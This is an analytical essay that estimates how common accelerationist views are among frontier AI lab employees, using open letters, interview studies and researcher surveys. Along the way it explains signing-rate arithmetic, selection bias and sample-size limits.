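# How common accelerationist views are among AI lab employees: the evidence

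## What counts as accelerationist, and who counts as lab staff

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), accelerationism is a family of views that AI should advance faster or that nobody should deliberately slow it down. These views matter especially inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, usually listed as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. People at these companies build the technology, and they also sign open letters, donate to politicians and occasionally resign in protest.

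Nobody appears to have published a poll of a random sample of AI lab staff, so any estimate of how many are accelerationists has to come from indirect evidence. It also depends on what "accelerationist" means and who counts as staff, and either definition alone can change the estimate substantially.

### Where the label comes from

The term "accelerationism" predates the AI debate. The critical theorist Benjamin Noys coined it for a strand of philosophy, associated mainly with Nick Land, which held that intensifying capitalism and technology would transform the social order.

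The version of accelerationism that matters for AI began almost as a joke. In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, an online movement that calls for unrestricted technological growth. Several users replied by asking what e/acc was, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists fear that AI could cause human extinction. "We decided to troll them a bit," Jezos said in a 2023 audio discussion, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*. Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

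The joke had an argument behind it, which Verdon, writing as beff, set out in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. He starts from physics, with the claim that matter tends to arrange itself to capture free energy and turn it into entropy. In his account, life does this well, intelligent life does it better, and capitalism is a kind of intelligence that steers resources towards whatever helps civilization grow. Planners cannot match it because they work from crude models and partial information, and their rules suppress the variety that adaptation depends on. He concludes that people should speed the process up. Because e/acc values intelligence regardless of what it runs on, it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life".

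The argument's weakness is that it goes from what the universe tends to do to what people should help it do. A reader's comment under the essay illustrates this with a doctor who refuses to treat a cancer patient because the patient's nutrients would return to nature.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought these ideas to a larger audience in October 2023 with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). He professes accelerationism by name, writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls the deaths that faster AI could have prevented a form of murder. He blames a long campaign of demoralization on ideas such as the precautionary principle, tech ethics and risk management, and he includes Beff Jezos in a list of "patron saints". But he is emphatically pro-human and nowhere looks forward to non-biological heirs. He wants 50 billion people on Earth and more beyond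 it, writes that the machines work for us, and insists that people will always be the masters of technology.

Verdon and Andreessen disagree about whether humans should stay in charge. Neither wrote as an employee of a frontier lab, and lab employees can share some of their views without adopting the "e/acc" label. Counting the people who put "e/acc" in their profiles would measure the size of an online scene rather than the number of people who hold the views.

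### Three views under one label

The label "accelerationist" covers at least three views. *Speed preference* is wanting AI progress to be faster than it is now. *Opposition to restraint* is rejecting binding safety rules or any coordinated ability to slow AI. *Successionism* is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity or take over its decisions. Verdon's essay contains all three views, while Andreessen's manifesto contains only the first two.

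An ordinary employee can consistently hold one of these views without the others. For example, a researcher whose father has Parkinson's disease might want AI to move faster so that a treatment arrives in time, but also want the law to require safety tests before release, because a serious accident could set the whole field back. She has a speed preference but none of the other accelerationist views. An engineer on her team might think the present pace is fast enough but oppose restraint because he expects regulators to handle everything badly. A third colleague might believe that digital minds could one day deserve to inherit the world, but be happy to spend a century building them because a botched successor is the outcome he fears most. He is a successionist who favors caution.

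The OpenAI employee known online as roon, whom readers often count among the enthusiasts for fast progress, is a real example. He signed the 2026 pacing statement, in which lab staff sought government help to build tools for slowing AI if that ever became necessary, as Fortune (2026) reported. This is consistent with enthusiasm for fast progress, since someone can favor speed and still want the ability to slow down. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi, reproduces roon's remark that he had signed under his real name and that the organizers thought the pseudonym was cooler.

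The share of accelerationists at a lab therefore depends on how the term is defined. Suppose 40 people at a lab of 100 want faster progress, 15 oppose restraint and 5 are successionists. If one view defines the term, the share is 40%, 15% or 5%, depending on the view. If holding any of the three is enough, the share is between 40% and 60%, depending on how much the groups overlap. If an accelerationist must hold all three, the share is at most 5% and may be zero.

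Opposition to restraint, as defined here, can mean opposing either binding rules or a coordinated ability to slow AI down. The 2024 letter in which lab staff backed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, is evidence about views on binding rules, while the pacing statement is evidence about views on coordinated slowing. An employee could consistently sign one and refuse the other, since a person can reject a particular safety law and still want governments to be able to slow AI together.

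Working at a frontier lab should not by itself make someone an accelerationist. Everyone who works at one helps AI along to some degree, so that definition would put the share near 100% whatever employees believed. Many people whose work speeds up AI wish that everyone would go slower, and typically do the work because they think a rival would otherwise do it with less care.

### Whose views

"Staff" is almost as unclear as "accelerationist", because a frontier lab employs people who train models, people who keep products running, and a growing number of people who sell. The research group Epoch AI found that sales and related roles rose within a year from 17% to 31% of job openings at Anthropic, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. These are shares of openings, not of current employees, but they show that the workforce is shifting toward sales.

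Counting only technical staff does not fully solve the problem. Epoch AI found that the growth in sales hiring was concentrated in technical roles that help clients use AI. An engineer who installs a model at a bank counts as technical staff but has little say in how soon the next model arrives. The people who design and train models are the right population for studying who shapes the pace of AI, while a study of a company's overall politics should include everyone on the payroll. Public headcounts seldom separate model developers from other employees, so counting all staff is the practical default.

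Headcounts matter most for September 2024, the date of the SB 1047 letter, and July 2026, the date of the pacing statement, but the available figures are poor.

The firmest headcount comes from Anthropic. On October 26, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a public sale of shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports the filing's count of about 5,300 employees on September 30. The data vendor TrueUp lists 4,000 for roughly July, up 171% in twelve months. Growth between the two dates explains part of the gap. At that rate, which is nearly 9% a month, 5,300 employees at the end of September implies about 4,500 at the end of July.

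The only figure for OpenAI's workforce in February 2026 is an upper limit, an estimated "fewer than 10,000" in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). For September 2024, the nearest counts are from late 2023, when The Information reported 770 people at OpenAI and 300 at Anthropic. Both companies were growing so fast that these counts were badly out of date by September. If each had grown at a steady percentage rate between the known points, Anthropic would have had 650 to 700 people that month and OpenAI fewer than 1,900. These interpolations are rough, because hiring is rarely so steady.

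Staff at the other three labs are harder to count because each lab is part of a larger company. xAI is now in the same SpaceX AI unit as the social network X, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Even a headcount for that unit would therefore mix people who build models with people who work on X.

| Lab | Nearest figure to September 2024 | Nearest figure to July 2026 | Main uncertainty |
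|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 770 in late 2023 (The Information); below about 1,900 by interpolation | Fewer than 10,000 in February 2026 (Axios) | The 2026 figure is a ceiling, and the true number could be far lower |
| Anthropic | 300 in late 2023 (The Information); 650 to 700 by interpolation | 4,000 in about July (TrueUp); 5,300 on September 30 (EconoTimes) | Very fast growth, so a few weeks matter |
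| Google DeepMind | No firm figure | No firm figure; parent company Alphabet had nearly 200,000 in 2025 (Axios) | Letters often list signers under "Google" as a whole |
| Meta (AI staff) | No firm figure | No firm figure | No clear line between AI staff and the rest |
| xAI | No firm figure | No firm figure | Shares a unit with X (Axios) |

In February 2026 more than 160 people at Google signed a letter about limits on military AI, Axios reported. That is less than 0.1% of Alphabet's employees. It might be a noticeable fraction of Google DeepMind if most of the signers worked there, but nobody can check that without the lab's headcount and a list of its staff. Because of such gaps, estimates like those below are feasible for Anthropic, rough for OpenAI and nearly impossible for the other labs.

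### From signatures to shares

Nearly all the evidence about lab staff comes from people who chose to provide it, so it is prone to *selection bias*, the error that arises when people who answer, sign, post or donate differ from those who do not. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 are accelerationists. Half of the accelerationists post about AI online, as does a tenth of everyone else, which gives 100 accelerationist posters and 80 others. A reader who judged the lab by these 180 people would conclude that 56% of its staff are accelerationists, when the true figure is 20%. Following the same people for another year would not correct the error, because it comes from who posts.

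Letters have the same problem, but they allow some simple arithmetic. Let N be the number of employees, and let s be the number who sign a letter that no accelerationist would sign. None of the signers is then an accelerationist, so the accelerationist share is at most

1 − s/N.

This is an upper bound, and the lower bound is zero, because every non-signer might agree with the letter.

On July 28, 2026, the pacing statement had 533 signers from Anthropic, according to a copy of the public list posted online in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). If Anthropic had 5,000 staff, a round figure invented for illustration, signers would make up 10.7% of the company (s/N), and accelerationists could make up as much as 89%. That upper limit is correct but nearly useless, because it counts everyone who didn't sign as a possible accelerationist.

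To get further, one needs the *signing rate*, r: the fraction of people who agree with a letter and actually sign it. If A employees agree, then s = r × A, and the share who agree is

A/N = (s/N)/r.

The same 533 signatures now support very different conclusions.

| Signing rate (r) | Share who agree | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11% | 89% |
| 50% | 21% | 79% |
| 30% | 36% | 64% |
| 20% | 53% | 47% |
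| 15% | 71% | 29% |
| 12% | 89% | 11% |
| 10.7% | 100% | 0% |

Small changes in the signing rate, r, matter more when r is low, because r is in the denominator. Lowering it from 15% to 14% moves the result by five percentage points, while lowering it from 50% to 49% moves it by less than half a point. The signing rate is likely to be low, since most people who agree with a petition never sign it, but nobody observes it. Measuring it would require asking a random sample of staff, in confidence, whether they agreed with the letter, and comparing their answers with the signatures. Anyone who could do that could instead ask the same sample about accelerationism directly.

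In the last column of the table, "everyone else" includes people who have no opinion, people who never saw the letter and wouldn't care about it, and people who like the aim but think the plan would fail. Even if r were known to be exactly 20%, the 47% would be only an upper limit on the accelerationist share, and only if "accelerationist" means opposing restraint. It doesn't limit how many employees want more speed or would welcome a machine successor, because people with either wish can in good faith sign a letter about the ability to slow AI.

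The result also depends on which staff are counted. If half of the 5,000 were technical staff and all 533 signers came from that half, the signers would be 21% of technical staff and the ceiling would fall to 79%. It would then be impossible for only 20% of those who agreed to have signed, because that would imply that 2,665 of the 2,500 technical staff agreed.

The assumption that no accelerationist would sign the pacing statement is shaky. The Decoder noted that the comments some signers attached to it show real disagreement among them. If one in ten of the 533 signers were accelerationists, the simple ceiling would rise from 89% to 90%, and the estimate at a signing rate (r) of 20% would rise from 47% to 52%. These changes are small compared with the uncertainty about r.

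An employee may not sign a letter because she is on leave, avoids public statements on principle, worries about her manager or visa, or thinks the letter is too weak. Some of these reasons vary a lot from letter to letter. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that just six current Anthropic employees had signed the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Taken alone, that count would allow an accelerationist share above 99%. Nine months later, 533 signed the pacing statement, an increase far greater than the company's growth over that period. The 2025 statement demanded much more, and none of the company's leaders had signed it, whereas its chief executive signed the 2026 statement. The difference in demands would change how many employees agreed, and the difference in leaders' support would change how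 many of those who agreed signed, but the totals alone cannot separate the two effects.

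## Surveys and interviews of lab employees

Asking employees directly avoids some of the problems with open letters. Answering confidentially is much less risky for an employee than signing a public letter, and an interviewer can record disagreement as well as agreement. But few researchers have questioned frontier-lab staff, and none appears to have asked whether AI should advance faster or slower.

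### Interviews about automated AI research

The fullest study is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). It concerns automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train their successors. Some researchers expect this to cause an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one, faster than the last. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger questioned 25 researchers about this prospect, roughly 14% of the 182 they had invited. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs at the time and four had previously worked at one. The rest were nine academics, three people from other companies and two from nonprofits.

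Seven participants came from a search for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight from conference workshops, and ten from recommendations and professional contacts. Some of those contacts came from MATS, a training program in AI alignment that also funded the study. People who write papers about self-improving AI, or who know alignment researchers, probably worry about AI more than the average lab engineer does. The interviewers tried to offset this by asking participants to recommend people who disagreed with them, but the sample probably still contains a smaller share of accelerationists than the labs do.

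Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other AI risk worse. In 17 interviews, participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

These totals cover the whole sample, but they set a minimum for lab staff. Only five participants did not name automated research as a top risk, so at least two of the seven current lab researchers must have named it, and at least six of the eleven participants who had ever worked at a frontier lab. The real numbers are probably higher, because Field and colleagues describe the participants with little concern as largely academics.

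Current lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics were more likely to expect major obstacles. Former lab researchers had mixed views. Every participant at a frontier lab reported regular discussions at work about AI improving itself, and some participants said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the labs.

None of this shows what pace lab researchers want. A researcher may expect automated AI research within a few years and dread it, or consider it the worst risk of all and still want their own lab to achieve it first. The figure of 20 out of 25 is decent evidence that researchers who think about the subject take the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence that they want to slow down.

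The counts are also somewhat uncertain. The first author alone developed the categories for the answers, and the authors used Anthropic's model Claude to classify participants' positions for the charts. They did not measure whether a second human reader would have classified the answers the same way. For example, according to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for internal use, but the body of the paper puts the number at ten, half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question. The two counts may rest on slightly different definitions, but a gap of seven people is large in a sample of 25.

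### Objections to red lines

The interviewers came closest to the subject of accelerationism when they asked about "red lines", which they defined as thresholds that should set off "a big response" from governments or AI companies once AI crosses them. Participants split over whether red lines were a good idea, while almost all favored greater transparency, for example through mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. A person can want both, and only five participants clearly expressed a preference for transparency over red lines.

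Participant 4, a research scientist at a frontier lab, argued against fixed thresholds. If governments agreed today to treat some near-term capability, such as automated AI research, as a red line, AI might reach that capability and turn out to be "not that big of a deal". The rule would still be in force, and "we may be actively harming ourselves actually by banning future progress". Participant 4 thought that any threshold set in advance would look "pretty silly" in hindsight, and wanted "a dynamic governance proposal" that could change as AI does.

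This is partly right, because people who write rules in advance have to guess which capabilities will be dangerous, and a bad guess could delay useful technology for years. But past thresholds looking silly is weak evidence that the next one will, especially if the next one is automated AI research. The interviewers had defined an intelligence explosion as a process that, past a certain point, sustains itself without human intervention. If such a process is possible, waiting to see whether the threshold was silly could mean losing the chance to respond. Participant 10, who used to work at a frontier lab, said red lines can come too early, which holds back beneficial development, or too late to be useful.

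The argument also depends on a red line being a ban. Under the interviewers' definition, the "big response" could be an emergency review or a temporary halt, which would do much less harm if the alarm proved false.

The published quotations don't make clear whether Participant 4 opposes restraint. "Dynamic governance" could mean rules that adapt to new evidence, which would require somebody to have the power to tighten them when the evidence is bad. A person who wants such rules might well support a coordinated ability to slow AI. But the phrase can also be a polite way to postpone every binding rule.

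Other objections were about whether red lines could work. Participant 5, also at a frontier lab, thought verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". Some participants said enforcement would probably require authoritarian control or surveillance that nobody could justify. Participant 24, a forecaster at a nonprofit, pointed out that a threshold precise enough to enforce, such as a score on a particular test, becomes a worse measure of the danger it is supposed to track. Participant 8, a former lab researcher, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

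An accelerationist could make any of these objections, but so could someone who wants AI to slow down and thinks red lines would fail. Counting people who dislike red lines would therefore overstate opposition to restraint. The interviewers also had an optional question about an international treaty to prohibit AI systems from autonomously copying or improving themselves. That question is a much better test of support for binding, coordinated restraint, but the paper does not include a tally of the answers.

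### How little seven people can settle

Even a perfectly random sample of seven would leave most of the question open. Suppose that a share p of all lab employees hold some view, and that a researcher picks seven employees at random. The chance that none of the seven holds the view is

(1 − p)⁷.

The usual convention is to treat a value of p as implausible if it would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for p gives

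p = 1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.35.

Even if all seven rejected the view, up to about 35% of lab employees could plausibly hold it, or 1,750 people at a company of 5,000. The same calculation gives the number of random interviews needed to narrow this range.

| Random employees questioned, none of whom holds the view | Largest plausible share (one-sided 95% limit) |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 29 | 10% |
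| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A mixed result would be even less informative. If three of the seven held the view, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to about 77%, allowing a 5% chance of error at each end.

These limits understate the uncertainty because the seven were not a random sample. The formula accounts only for chance variation in sampling, not for selection bias, and 157 of the 182 people invited did not give an interview. Even if all 25 participants had rejected some view, up to 86% of those invited could have held it. I doubt the true share is anywhere near that high, but the interviews cannot rule it out.

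Pooling studies doesn't help much either. Field and colleagues cite two earlier interview studies, one by Owen with eight researchers and one by Leibowich and colleagues with five, but both focused on forecasts and possible obstacles to automated AI research rather than on what anyone should do about it.

### Safety experts in 2023

An older survey has more answers about restraint, but from a narrower group. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reported the results in June 2023 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization. The researchers invited 92 experts from academia, civil society and companies that they called "AGI labs". They defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Fifty-one people (55%) replied.

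The respondents rated 50 statements about what these labs should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Lab employees agreed most, averaging 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. Only 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement. The statement that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities ranked 16th in support.

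These results show little opposition to restraint, but they probably understate how common it was among lab employees in 2023. Schuett and colleagues picked people for their expertise in AGI safety and governance, and such employees are the most likely to approve of safety measures. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to publish their names, 12 worked at a frontier lab, 11 of them at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic.

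The statements were also mostly about what companies should do by themselves. An engineer who thinks every regulator is incompetent could still agree that his employer should test its models, hire outside auditors and pause if something looks dangerous. Agreement was weaker for several statements about pace or government involvement. The statement that labs should not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones drew the most disagreement, at 16.2%, and ranked 49th. Increasing computing power only gradually ranked 41st, registering large training runs with a government body 43rd, and notifying one before deployment 46th. Even these statements had positive average scores, and reporting safety incidents to government and other labs ranked tenth, so respondents did not generally oppose government involvement. The rankings combine all three groups of experts, which did not differ significantly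 on any single statement.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic has grown so much that at least 94% of its current staff joined after the survey, and their opinions may be quite different from those of the few safety specialists who were there at the start.

### Anonymous surveys about whistleblowing

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, or AIWI, is a nonprofit that supports AI employees who want to report dangers or misconduct. It has opened an anonymous survey to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The core questions take about five minutes, and an extended set takes another ten. Coventry University helped develop the survey, and its ethics board approved the questions.

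An anonymous survey of lab employees has to check that respondents work at a lab without learning who they are. AIWI recruits through channels that give it a first indication of where people work. It also asks trivial questions that only an insider should be able to answer, looks for odd patterns in how people move through the survey, and removes contradictory responses afterwards. These checks should stop most casual impostors, but a former employee, or someone who got the answers from a friend at the company, could probably still pass.

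The checks are also hard to reconcile with the promise of anonymity. AIWI advertises "no metadata collection" but also says that it monitors metadata on survey completion. It may mean only that it collects nothing that identifies a person, but nervous employees, whom the survey most needs to reach, could reasonably hesitate. All questions are optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, so a reliable breakdown by lab may be impossible.

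AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public so far. The report would be of limited use for estimating accelerationism. The listed topics are awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosing them, and they don't include regulation or the pace of AI development. A whistleblowing survey is also likely to attract employees with concerns to report and miss contented employees who would like their company to move faster.

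*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) reports some findings from an earlier anonymous survey, which AIWI ran under its former name, OAISIS. Staff either did not know of channels for raising concerns or feared retaliation if they used them, though the paper gives no percentages for this finding. One employee expected official reporting to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". The same quotation appears in AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign post that draws on interviews with current and former insiders. The survey and the interviews therefore seem to overlap and should not be treated as independent confirmations.

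In the campaign post, AIWI also says that every insider it had spoken to wanted companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Such agreement is not very surprising among people who talk to a whistleblowing charity. Even a convinced accelerationist could support the request, since publishing these policies does not delay any model.

The fear of retaliation matters more. If employees expect trouble for criticizing their company's safety practices, some who want more caution will keep quiet in public. Those who favor speed may have less to fear from their managers, although that surely depends on the lab. Public statements would then make employees look more accelerationist than they are.

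### Polls inside the companies

Companies can survey their own staff far more easily than outsiders can, and some have published the results. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It recruited them through internal channels and by directly approaching people on a range of teams. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* put the company's size at 3,000 employees that December, so the survey reached roughly 4% of the staff.

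The study examined how employees used Claude in their work. On average, they said they used it for 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. Several had mixed feelings about this. One was optimistic in the short term, but added that "in the long term I think AI will end up doing everything" and make many people irrelevant. This is a worry about the long-term outcome, and it doesn't show whether the employee would prefer slower development. The key findings don't cover regulation or how fast employees want AI to advance.

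Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*, reported that OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and that half of them expected it within 15 years. These votes were forecasts, made partly for fun, and they don't show when employees wanted AGI to arrive, since a person who predicts 2035 may be hoping for 2030 or for 2100.

An April 2023 poll at Conjecture, a small AI company, asked staff about AI timelines and risks. Twenty-three employees answered at least part of it. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would escape human control and cause human extinction was 70%. When the question included deliberate misuse, the median was 80%. Accelerationists like Andreessen would presumably give much lower estimates, so Conjecture probably employed few of them.

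It would be rash to extend that result to OpenAI, Meta or the industry as a whole. One reader of the poll commented that Conjecture's founder put the chance of doom at around 90% and had started the company to work on alignment, so he would attract people who agreed with him. The commenter added that similar numbers from Facebook's AI employees would be much stronger evidence. I think this is right, and that a poll at a lab whose leaders are known for wanting to move fast would also partly measure whom those leaders attracted.

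Outside investigators have reported concern at larger companies too. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report commissioned by the US government that found significant worries about safety among workers at some leading labs. This shows that some workers have these worries, but gives no usable estimate of how many.

Another possible source is Blind, an app on which employees verify their employer with a work email address and then post anonymously. A Blind poll about the pace or regulation of AI development could be quite informative, because respondents would have some proof of employment and could answer anonymously. But it would suffer from selection bias, since only users who noticed the poll would vote. No such poll of frontier-lab staff appears to be public.

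### The question nobody has asked

No published study appears to have asked a random sample of frontier-lab employees whether they want AI to advance faster, slower or at its present pace. None seems to have asked such a sample whether they would accept binding safety rules, whether governments should be able to slow AI together, or whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. The interviews about red lines touch on opposition to restraint. Almost all the survey evidence on speed preference and successionism comes from AI researchers in general.

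The survey would not need to be large. To measure a share p to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about

1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.05²

random responses. If the true share were 20%, that would be about 246 people. Anthropic already had 132 people answering questions in 2025. Had it chosen them at random and added one question about pace, it could have measured a share of 20% to within about seven points.

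Getting people to reply would be harder. Suppose a lab surveyed a random sample, achieved the same 55% response rate as GovAI, and found that 20% of respondents wanted faster progress. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 11%, if no nonrespondents agreed, to 56%, if all of them did. Narrowing that range would require repeated reminders and a credible promise that no manager would see individual answers. An outside polling firm could probably make that promise more convincingly than the employer, but it would still need the employer's cooperation because only the company has a complete list of its staff.

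## Surveys of AI researchers in general

Several teams have asked AI researchers in general how fast AI should advance. Two of their surveys have thousands of respondents, compared with dozens in the lab studies. But most of those respondents work at universities, so their answers are only a starting point for estimating what lab staff want.

### The 2023 question about pace

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the best-known of these surveys in October 2023. It tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at five top AI conferences or in one leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports that the survey team found 18,459 working email addresses, offered each person $50, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting mainly people with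 strong views about AI risk.

AI Impacts asked a random subset of respondents what "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", and told them to assume that "any change in speed affects all projects equally".

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* lists 675 responses to this question. Grace and colleagues excluded 29 people who answered "other". The published percentages fit the remaining 646 exactly, so the head counts below are calculated from that total.

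| Preferred rate of progress | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 31 |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | 193 |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 174 |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% | 147 |
| Much faster | 15.6% | 101 |

About 38% wanted faster progress and 35% wanted slower progress, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The share who chose "much faster" has a margin of sampling error of about three percentage points either way.

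### What "much faster" measures

All 38% wanted faster progress, but few people would call someone an accelerationist for wanting it *somewhat* faster. The 15.6% who chose "much faster" are the closest measure of the accelerationist share, because they picked the most extreme option on a balanced scale in a large survey that did not advertise its subject.

The share of respondents who preferred faster progress is not a share of accelerationists. Respondents were asked which pace would make them most hopeful, and someone can want faster progress and still support safety rules. Other answers in the survey suggest that many respondents wanted speed but also some caution. When AI Impacts asked how much priority society should give to AI safety research, 70% wanted more and only 8% wanted less. Even if everyone in that 8% also wanted much faster progress, nearly half of the "much faster" group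 would still want safety research to keep at least its current priority.

Respondents also had to assume that all projects speed up or slow down together. This makes the question a cleaner measure of the pace people want for the world, but it removes competition, a common argument for hurrying. People who speed AI up only because they fear a less careful rival could honestly answer "somewhat slower".

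The answers also date from October 2023. AI has since advanced so quickly that someone who wanted much faster progress then might now be content with the pace, or alarmed by it. The answers do not measure successionism or opposition to restraint.

### Who answered

People concerned about AI risk may have been more likely to take the survey. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) point out in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

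In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader concedes that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but argues that there are too few of them to affect the results much. In the survey, 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them were safety researchers and none chose "much faster", removing them all from the sample would raise the "much faster" share only from 15.6% to 17.4%.

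Some researchers may also have refused to take part because they dislike this kind of survey. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people could make up around 10% of nonrespondents, though AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely. If they did, and all of them wanted much faster progress, the share among everyone invited would be about 23%, still far from a majority. The other nonrespondents may also have differed from respondents in ways nobody has measured.

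The shortage of industry researchers among respondents is a bigger problem for an estimate about labs. Grace and colleagues looked up the careers of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents, and found that people working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. They did not publish the answers about pace by sector.

### "As quickly as possible"

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) surveyed 4,260 people who had written AI-related papers. Their sample was larger than AI Impacts', but their response rate was lower. O'Donovan and colleagues put the rate at 7.6% and AI Impacts puts it at 4%, mostly because they define it differently. Of the people invited, 7.6% started the survey, but UCL analyzed answers from only 4.3%. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organizations.

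The UCL team asked respondents whether they agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that 29% agreed and four in ten disagreed. The team first published its results in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

The 29% figure is nearly double the share who had told AI Impacts eight months earlier that they wanted "much faster" progress, but the surveys asked different kinds of question, so the results don't show that accelerationism doubled. The later survey asked whether respondents agreed with a statement, which people tend to do, while AI Impacts offered a choice of speeds. "As quickly as possible" is also ambiguous, because a cautious researcher could take it to mean as quickly as possible without causing a disaster. The 29% probably includes many people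 with fairly mild views.

The same survey included an open question asking researchers what one thing most worried them about AI. In response, 1.0% wrote that progress might stall or pause, and 1.6% mentioned its speed. Far more named malicious use (10.6%) or misinformation (8.8%). Someone can want fast progress without worrying most about a slowdown, so the 1.0% figure doesn't estimate how many researchers want fast progress. But it suggests that committed accelerationists, who see delay as the main danger, were rare among these researchers.

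O'Donovan and colleagues looked for differences between sectors, but their paper reports none for the question about speed. Researchers at firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. However, similar shares of academics and industry researchers (about 47% and 43%) thought AI companies should need the original creator's explicit permission to train on text or images. This is weak evidence about opposition to restraint in general, since an engineer could support copyright rules and reject every safety law, but it does not suggest that people in industry object to all rules on principle.

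O'Donovan and colleagues describe two other surveys. In one, 23% of the 475 members surveyed from a scientific society for AI put the direct pursuit of AGI ahead of designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. In the other, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and found that they were more optimistic about the technology than the public but shared its desire for more regulation.

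### When to build AGI

Only one of these surveys has a published figure for the pace people in industry want, and that figure is based on a handful of answers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI professionals, about 10% of the 1,090 he emailed. Most of the people he invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. He later led the 25 interviews about automated AI research.

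One survey asked when "we should build AGI" and offered four answers: never; eventually, but not soon; soon, but not as fast as possible; and as fast as possible. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". Industry professionals were more divided, "with 36 preferring rapid development".

The number 36 is almost certainly a percentage. It can't be a count of people, because Field gives the industry share of his sample as 16.3%, which would be only 18 of the 111. The industry group probably had just 14 people, since his percentages for each type of job fit a total of 86 respondents, presumably those who stayed long enough to describe their work. The group's average scores on other questions also fit 14, and five out of 14 is 36%.

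Only five of the 14 industry respondents preferred rapid development. Even if Field had picked the 14 at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 65%. It is unclear whether "rapid" covers only "as fast as possible" or also includes "soon". "Industry" means any company that employs AI engineers or researchers, so possibly none of the five worked at a frontier lab.

On average, the industry group agreed more than academics or safety researchers did that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, but it also disagreed most with the statement that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. The group had 14 people, so these differences could be due to chance, but they fit the pattern in AI Impacts' data, where respondents who want faster progress often also value safety research.

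### How quickly the answers age

Researchers' opinions about AI have shifted before. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reported a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would have extremely good results for humanity. By 2023, the median in AI Impacts' survey was 10%. The 2019 survey predates ChatGPT and is now useful only as history, and the 2023 and 2024 answers about pace could also be going out of date.

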